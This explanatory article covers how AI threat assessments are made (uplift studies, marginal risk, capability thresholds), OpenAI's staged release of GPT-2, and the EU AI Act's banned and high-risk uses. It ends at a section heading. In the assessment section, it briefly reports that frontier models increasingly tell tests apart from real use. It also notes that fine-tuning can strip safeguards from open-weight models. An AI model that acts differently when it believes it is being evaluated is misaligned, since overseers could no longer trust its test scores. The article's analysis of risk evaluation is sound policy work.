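# Disputes over which AI technologies are dangerous enough to restrict

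## How a threat assessment of an AI system is made

Since 2019, AI developers and governments have restricted some AI systems as too dangerous for general use. A developer may keep a model to itself or sell access only to vetted customers. A legislature may ban a particular use of AI or set requirements for every model above a certain size, and a government may require a licence to export a model. Critics usually object that the danger is exaggerated, or that the restriction affects one company while its competitors keep selling similar systems.

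Each restriction rests on a threat assessment, which is a judgement of how much harm a technology could cause, how likely that harm is, and what evidence supports those estimates. Risk is usually defined in terms of the likelihood and magnitude of harm, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this definition to AI. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, argues from this definition that a model's risk changes with the conditions under which people use it, so the same model can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another.

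Most of the contested systems are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that finds security holes in software, for example, helps both engineers trying to fix them and criminals trying to exploit them. Developers use safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse harmful requests, to try to prevent misuse without blocking legitimate work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

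Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can undo the safeguards by training the model further. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

### From a test result to a restriction

Assessors begin by measuring what the model can do. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed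 the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

This is the part of an assessment closest to plain measurement, but it still involves choices. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 2 successes out of 10 fit a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Models also succeed more often when they are allowed to process more text while they work, and the testers have found no plateau, so a model that fails with one text budget may succeed with a larger one. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, adds that standard tests miss much of the complexity of the real world. A newer problem is that the most capable models (frontier models) increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and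 that makes a reassuring score harder to trust.

Assessors then have to work out what real attackers could do with the model. They measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. In an uplift study, two groups do the same task, such as planning an attack, but only one group can use the model. Specialists then grade the results. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, developers largely agree on three conditions for a result to count. The participants must be non-experts, the model's help must make it possible to produce and use a weapon reliably, and the uplift must be "material", which means statistically significant and of meaningful size.

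A highly graded plan is still far from an attack, so somebody has to judge how much a better plan raises the odds of success. No statistical test can determine how large an increase is meaningful. Estimates of those odds can also vary widely with the method. Anterola and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview completes an intrusion into a company 60% of the time if they take the success rate directly from the simulated network. If they instead multiply success rates for each phase of the attack, taken from a study of ransomware, the estimate is 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference.

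Most of the disputes start with the comparison to what attackers can already do. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. As an invented example, suppose that criminals try a certain kind of attack 100 times a year and that each success costs the victims $50 million. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $50 million a year. With the model, 2% succeed and the expected loss is $100 million a year, so the marginal risk is $50 million a year.

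Now suppose that a rival company already sells a model with which 1.9% of attempts succeed. The expected loss was already $95 million before the new model came out, so the same new model adds only $5 million. Whoever wants to restrict it will quote $50 million and its developer will quote $5 million, and both figures are calculated correctly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate over open-weight models. The case for this approach is strong, because a restriction achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework. The assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk, examines the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend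 against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the research of the time, they found that research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

When a model's risk is measured against rivals' models, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the success rate in the invented example by a tenth of a percentage point. Each can truthfully report that it added $5 million, but together they have added $50 million. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without showing up in anyone's assessment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects such comparisons for open-weight releases as a "slippery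 slope". They also favor companies that release later. The company that raised attackers' success rate from 1% to 1.9% added $45 million, but a company that follows it with a slightly better model looks nearly harmless.

Developers use different baselines to assess how much a model adds to a threat. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Amazon measures help with cyberattacks against other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline changes as those tools change. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold against a world without generative AI, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its framework also allows a comparison with competitors' models to justify a release.

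Once the risk has been estimated, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Other dangerous industries state the limit as a level of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for a decision, but they recommend that companies first define an acceptable risk and then derive the capability threshold from it.

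Deciding what level of risk is acceptable is a value judgement. It depends on how one weighs harms against benefits, how much burden one is willing to impose for safety, and how one handles uncertainty. Few developers have made that judgement in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every developer it graded a score below 25% for defining risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

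The wording of the capability thresholds also varies a good deal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' cyber thresholds and finds them only weakly connected to evidence. Magic, a small developer, sets its threshold at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, sets its threshold at automated attacks that "could cause critical damage".

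Such differences can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold in April 2026, the company added safeguards and a programme of vetted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues think that it also met OpenAI's definition. But Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its framework in February 2026, so the model had no cyber threshold to cross. Anthropic still limited access to it, at its own discretion.

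Legislators often avoid assessing danger directly by basing rules on a proxy that is easier to measure. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" but consider it useful as a first filter. Another candidate is perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text.

The last step is to choose a measure, such as more filters, customer vetting, delay, or a ban. A capability threshold gives little guidance here because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, it becomes hard to say how strong the countermeasure should be once the threshold is no longer tied to a concrete accident or attack.

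### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to restore that tie. Their aim is a minimum threshold that every developer could share and outsiders could audit, and for that they need a unit into which they can translate the companies' different wordings. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they choose expected harm. It is the "primitive" of their method, the basic quantity from which the rest follows, and they calculate it as in the invented example:

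expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Assessors calculate the expected loss from each kind of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. AI can add harm through any of the three factors. In the invented example, it raised only the success rate. If it also drew in new attackers and doubled the attempts to 200, the expected loss would be $200 million, and the model would have added $150 million instead of $50 million.

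To estimate losses from phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their passwords, Anterola and colleagues start from 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion a year. They assume that selling a model like Mythos Preview to the public would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. They apply the higher success rate only to the new attempts. If the attackers behind the original 80 million attempts also used the model, the same inputs would add another $16 billion.

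Ten such calculations add up to $67.9 billion a year for public access. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor for how the developer makes the model available.

| Availability | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
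| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The exposure factors are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues freely admit, so this result does not show that open-weight models are more dangerous or that vetted access is safer. Open weights come out twice as harmful as public access because they set the factor for open weights at 2. To replace the guesses, auditors would have to measure how often impostors pass a vetting procedure, how often jailbreaks succeed and how well developers guard their weights against theft.

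Other inputs for cyberattacks are better supported. Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, using an estimate that drew on 27 earlier ones, although its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The success rates on the simulated network come from actual tests. But they guessed how to divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, choosing numbers that would add up, and they also guessed the number of extra attempts. They leave out any help AI gives defenders.

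The dollar totals should be read with caution, because their method yields $49.9 billion a year even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Nearly all of that comes from common fraud and malware. They take their benchmark of $1 billion from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident. On these assumptions, many models would have exceeded the benchmark long before Mythos Preview.

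The proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at all on a fixed budget. The proposal requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the matter. But with the kind of interval it uses, a single success always meets that condition.

The method produces no number for biological weapons, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how many die. The evidence consists of test scores, mostly on knowledge and on solving laboratory problems, a few small uplift trials, and expert opinion about attacks that have not taken place. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole path to a weapon, has been confirmed by independent researchers and has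 not already been mastered by current models.

Automated AI research, in which models speed up the making of better models, is assessed differently because it leads to no single kind of harm. The assessment measures the pace of progress, and the threshold is five times the usual rate for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's threshold of double the usual rate over a year is equivalent, since each yields one extra year's worth of progress. Anterola and colleagues measure the pace with a composite of many benchmark scores. By that measure, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier rate, well short of five. The scores and release dates are measured, but the earlier rate is less certain because they drew it from just two older models. It is also unclear whether any acceleration comes from AI doing the research rather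 than from more computing power or more staff.

### Who makes the assessments

AI developers mostly assess their own systems. They set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, of which the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first versions of all three predate the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether its model has passed and earns money from the release. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Companies can also benefit from an alarming assessment, since it advertises the power of the product and may lead to rules that burden competitors more. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*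 (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement with food and medicines, where manufacturers long ago lost the right to be the sole judges of their products' safety.

State institutes such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no model to sell, which is the best reason to give their findings more weight. But they have interests of their own, because each answers to a government that wants a strong AI industry and an advantage over its adversaries, and each needs developers' cooperation to test models before release.

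Legislators have the best claim to decide what risk a society should accept, but they need rules that an official can apply and a court can uphold, so they favour proxies. They also tend to leave others to work out how to assess the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that European and Californian law both call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method largely undefined. California's law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, however lax those frameworks are.

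The disputes since 2019 concern very different technologies, and the accuser is sometimes a government, sometimes a competitor and sometimes the developer itself. The same four questions come up in them:

- What can the system do?
- What does it add to what is already available?
- Do the safeguards hold?
- Does the restriction fall on everyone with the same capability?

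## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". AI researchers normally published their models with their papers so others could check the results and build on them. The decision started the first widespread debate over whether a language model was too dangerous to release.

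OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. By predicting one word after another, it could continue any opening a user typed in. Its best-known sample continued a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and included a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. The method was not new, but GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor. It made obvious mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. Even on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

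OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The evidence was thin, consisting mainly of samples of GPT-2's writing, plus a demonstration that the model could write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating after fine-tuning (further training) on real ones. OpenAI reported no test of whether a spammer or propagandist would do better with the model than without it. It called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an "experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

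In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane reconstructs how OpenAI reached its decision. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled people urging OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May, and the samples he posted alarmed his colleagues. Google researchers then published a related method and named "realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected others to release such models in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first. Cameron also described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing". He expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted researchers to change their publishing habits before then.

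In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and studies the risks between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

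OpenAI originally listed the three smaller versions of GPT-2 as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. While it withheld the larger versions from the public, it shared them with a few research partners under legal agreements.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told The Verge that writing quality rarely limits misinformation, because much of it consists of passages copied from other stories. He added that spam filters also check signals such as the sender's IP address, so fluent text alone does not get a spammer past them. Rao accepted that people could misuse GPT-2 but thought the marginal risk was small, because the model gave them little they did not already have. He complained that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving otherwise.

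Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, took automated misinformation more seriously, but she objected that withholding one model would not stop it, since any determined and well-funded group, including a state, could build its own. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient defending OpenAI, replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

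Other critics argued that GPT-2 was only a small advance. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." But the size of the improvement depended on the test. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is also a poor measure of danger, because it indicates little about whether anyone could use the model to run a disinformation campaign.

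Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, accepted part of the criticism. He told The Verge that the company had meant to warn about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2, and that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". He also argued that a release would be irreversible. Irreversibility is a good reason to delay when the evidence is poor, but by itself it would justify delaying almost any model.

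Another complaint was that the decision held back research. Training such a model took more computing power than most universities could afford, so academics who wanted to study GPT-2 or look for countermeasures depended on OpenAI to share it. Anandkumar said the decision had "put academics at a big disadvantage", and told VentureBeat that it hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources while hardly hindering malicious users. Brundage answered that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of this trade-off and was considering inviting more people to test the model.

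Critics also blamed OpenAI for the press coverage. The company had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and, as The Next Web recounted, many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. According to one headline, the system had to be "kept locked up for the good of humanity". Rao thought that OpenAI had primed reporters with this story. Brundage replied that OpenAI had told them about the model's failures and had hoped they would notice more when they tried it, but that this had only partly worked.

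### The evidence gathered during the staged release

The critics' claim that others could rebuild GPT-2 proved correct within months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He concluded in *Addendum* that his model would have had less impact than the original.

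Two master's students at Brown University did publish their version of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit. Neither student had worked on language models before. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. A government could easily afford that but most students could not, so the result supports both of Anandkumar's complaints.

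Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's articles. In their early work, the model continued a New York Times article and a person picked the best results. In one group of readers, 72% found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. But the person selecting the articles did some of the work a propagandist would have to do, and the quality of the average text matters more for mass-produced spam.

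Kreps and McCain therefore removed the human editor in their follow-up. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the staged release, includes the results. For each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

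| Version | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The smallest of the three scored significantly lower than the other two, whose scores were statistically indistinguishable. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it, even though one story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

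OpenAI said the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. But the 6.72 was the score of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had itself published less than three months earlier. Measured against the version from May, the full model's gain was 0.84 points instead of 0.19. A staged release thus risks the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The study also covered only one news topic, and it measured whether readers believed a story, not whether a campaign using such stories would change anyone's mind or save its organisers money.

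The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute examined a more specific threat, the use of GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (right-wing, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist) and compared the vocabulary and topics of the output with the sources. Each model quickly picked up the language of its ideology and mostly kept to its positions, though the right-wing model attacked Christianity for a few lines, apparently because a manifesto in its training text had set out its opponents' arguments in order to refute them. The experiment shows that an extremist group with some technical skill could have produced propaganda this way. The researchers did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or whether such groups were short of writers.

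The same researchers found that fine-tuning made the text harder to detect. In a small trial, Grover, which can also serve as a detector, flagged little of the fine-tuned models' output. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI built its own detectors. A simple one was right 88% of the time on unrestricted output from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% of the time on the full model's, compared with 50% for guessing. A better one reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI estimated that practical use would require 99.9% to 99.99%. Lower accuracy would produce many false alarms if machine-written text were rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human posts, so about five in six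 flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning. The talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no malicious code or large-scale misuse. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged it could not know of every threat. By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field an example of the full process.

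### False alarm or cheap practice?

OpenAI had predicted that GPT-2, and even more so its successors, would make spam and disinformation cheaper to produce. Many people have since treated GPT-2 as a false alarm. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mint recalled the episode and noted that far more powerful models had followed "without unleashing Armageddon". OpenAI had never predicted Armageddon, and nine quiet months with GPT-2 don't show whether its successors made spam and disinformation cheaper.

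There is a fairly strong case that the fear of amateurs misusing GPT-2 was a false alarm. OpenAI could watch amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from them was "not as immediate as we previously thought". The case is much weaker for states and organised criminals, who do not discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have the means and the motive to misuse the model, and knew that several governments had experimented with it. Successful misuse could also have gone unnoticed, because it would have looked like ordinary writing and detectors were poor.

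The lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred if misuse was likely to be noticed. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a certain group is misusing the model. If monitoring would catch this 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the belief to about 9%, but if it would catch it only 20% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 44%.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that even if the danger was small, the delay was useful practice for stronger models and did little harm. It produced a template for sharing models with outside researchers, the partners' studies, and a precedent that some other developers followed. The Grover team, for instance, also held back its largest models at first. The burden fell mainly on researchers outside OpenAI, who had to do without the model or pay to rebuild it. OpenAI also lost some credibility, and the next developer to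 call a model dangerous would have to explain why its warning should be believed after GPT-2.

The lack of misuse does not show that the caution worked, either, because the result would have been the same if nobody had wanted to misuse the model. If lack of access had prevented misuse, it should have increased in late August, when the 774-million version and the students' copy were both available. OpenAI saw no increase before November, which counts somewhat against the idea that the delay prevented harm. But that period was only about eleven weeks, and the same gaps in monitoring apply.

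The value of withholding GPT-2 as practice also depends on whether developers later used staged release. Some tried this, but it works only if the developer can keep control of the weights. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

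OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an interface but kept the weights from everyone except Microsoft, an approach Tech Policy Press called "application open but research closed". OpenAI could therefore continue to control misuse, an ability it had given up with each staged release of GPT-2. But outside researchers had less access than they eventually got to GPT-2 in 2019, when they could download and examine the whole model.

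## The European Union's list of banned uses

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mostly restricts particular uses of AI, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from everyone regardless of intended use. The Act treats using face-matching software to unlock one's own phone very differently from using the same software to pick a stranger out of a crowd. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most others alone. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models.

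Legislators who ban specific uses can avoid judging how dangerous a model is. But they have to foresee the harmful uses, and regulators have to find out who is using a system for what.

García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the EU banned practices that nobody can use without putting its fundamental rights and values at risk. Legislators did not calculate expected harm to draw up the bans.

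Article 5 originally banned eight practices, which Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) summarises. A 2026 amendment added two more, on sexual imagery.

| Banned practice | Main limits of the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
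| Social scoring | Applies only if people suffer in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping facial images to build recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
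| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Allows some sorting of lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Allows three kinds of search |
| Generating intimate images of real people without consent | Allows general tools with adequate safeguards |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Allows general tools with adequate safeguards, and authorised work such as criminal investigations |

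The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that violates them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have practical limits. For example, the word "solely" in the crime-prediction ban lets police use a risk score that also draws on verifiable facts about a person's conduct. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as inherent violations of fundamental rights but adds that each case needs its own assessment.

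### High-risk uses and the provider's exemption

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Companies may sell systems for these uses, but they must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

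These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, the requirements take effect in August 2028.

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and must meet at least one of four conditions:

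- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews its findings.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption could cover a program that converts job applications into a standard format, but not one that ranks the applicants, because systems that profile people are never exempt.

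More than a hundred civil society organisations asked legislators in 2023 to remove this exemption because it let companies decide whether the law's main requirements applied to them, the same conflict of interest that arises when AI developers assess their own models. The case for the exemption is that Annex III describes whole fields of work, and without it a spelling checker in a court office might need the same paperwork as a system that recommends sentences. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register exempted systems in a public database. The final text keeps a simplified registration, so outsiders can still find out that a company has claimed the exemption. Companies must also document their reasoning, but only the authorities can demand to see it and check whether the claim was justified.

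### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Employers have used them to assess job applicants and monitor staff. The main objection is that the systems may not work, which makes this dispute unlike those over models that might be too capable.

The scientific case against emotion recognition comes from a review that the Association for Psychological Science commissioned from five researchers who disagreed about the nature of emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 1,000 studies to find out whether facial movements reveal feelings. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but Barrett told The Verge that they do so less than 30% of the time. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache, and expressions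 vary between cultures and situations. A camera that detects scowls quite accurately can therefore still be wrong about whether someone is angry.

A hypothetical example shows how often inferring anger from a scowl could be wrong. Suppose a camera records an office employee at 1,000 moments, and the employee is angry in 50 of them. If the employee scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the other 950, the camera records 15 angry scowls and 95 others. Only 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14%, would then indicate anger.

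Other psychologists think faces are more informative. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and that about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. But the associations do not show what any one person in the videos felt, and an employer who monitors staff would need to know what individuals feel.

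The Act's preamble adopts the review's criticism almost word for word, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity (the same expression can go with several emotions) and limited generalisability. Yet Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but the ban does not protect its customers. It also does not cover police or border officials, who may use lie detectors under the high-risk rules. Systems that detect pain or fatigue, such as a drowsiness alarm for lorry drivers, do not count as emotion recognition, and neither does software that infers emotions from written text.

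If the science is as weak as the preamble suggests, it is equally weak at a border crossing. The narrow ban makes more sense as protection for people who cannot easily refuse, and the preamble mentions the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools. But that reasoning would also protect asylum seekers, who can refuse even less easily than employees. Outside the banned settings, organisations that use these systems generally have to tell the people exposed to them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

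### Live facial recognition in public

Police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Opponents argue that the systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Better software can fix that problem, but opponents also argue that even a perfect system would end anonymity in public.

The best-known evidence on face recognition errors comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Many algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was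 part of the cause. The most accurate algorithms had some of the smallest differences between groups.

Algorithms have improved considerably since then, but later tests show that the gaps also depend on how similar police require two faces to be before the system reports a match. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At a strict setting, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, although there were few false matches to compare. At looser settings, Black people were more likely to trigger a false match.

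In 2025 the laboratory reported on a different system, which British police used to search a database of custody photographs. At a loose setting, a search wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police had adopted a stricter setting to reduce this bias but reversed the decision after officers complained of losing leads. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. NIST's 2019 figures therefore no longer describe the best software, but a police force can recreate much of the bias by choosing a loose setting.

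A larger watchlist also produces more false matches. In the 2023 test, at the strict setting, the system made about one false match per 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. It recognised 89% of the people on the list. If 60,000 people cross a square and five of them are on the list, police can expect four or five correct alerts and one false one with the short list. With the long list they can expect ten false alerts, so about two-thirds of all alerts would point to the wrong person.

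The European Parliament and the member states disagreed over whether police should use live biometric identification at all. The Commission's 2021 draft banned it but allowed exceptions for serious crime. The member states wanted to widen the exceptions. Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban, rejecting an attempt by centre-right members to restore some exceptions. The two sides settled in December 2023, mostly on the member states' terms.

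Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes. The maximum sentence for these crimes must be at least four years in prison, though INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes them as carrying at least four years. A national law must first permit these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

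The ban does not cover national security agencies. It also does not cover private companies acting for themselves, which must follow data protection law instead, or searches of recorded footage, which count only as high-risk. The distinction between live and recorded footage mattered in Hungary in 2025, when parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act because attending a banned march is not a listed crime. But Article 5 applies only if the identification is "real-time", a term that includes short delays of unspecified length.

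### The 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images

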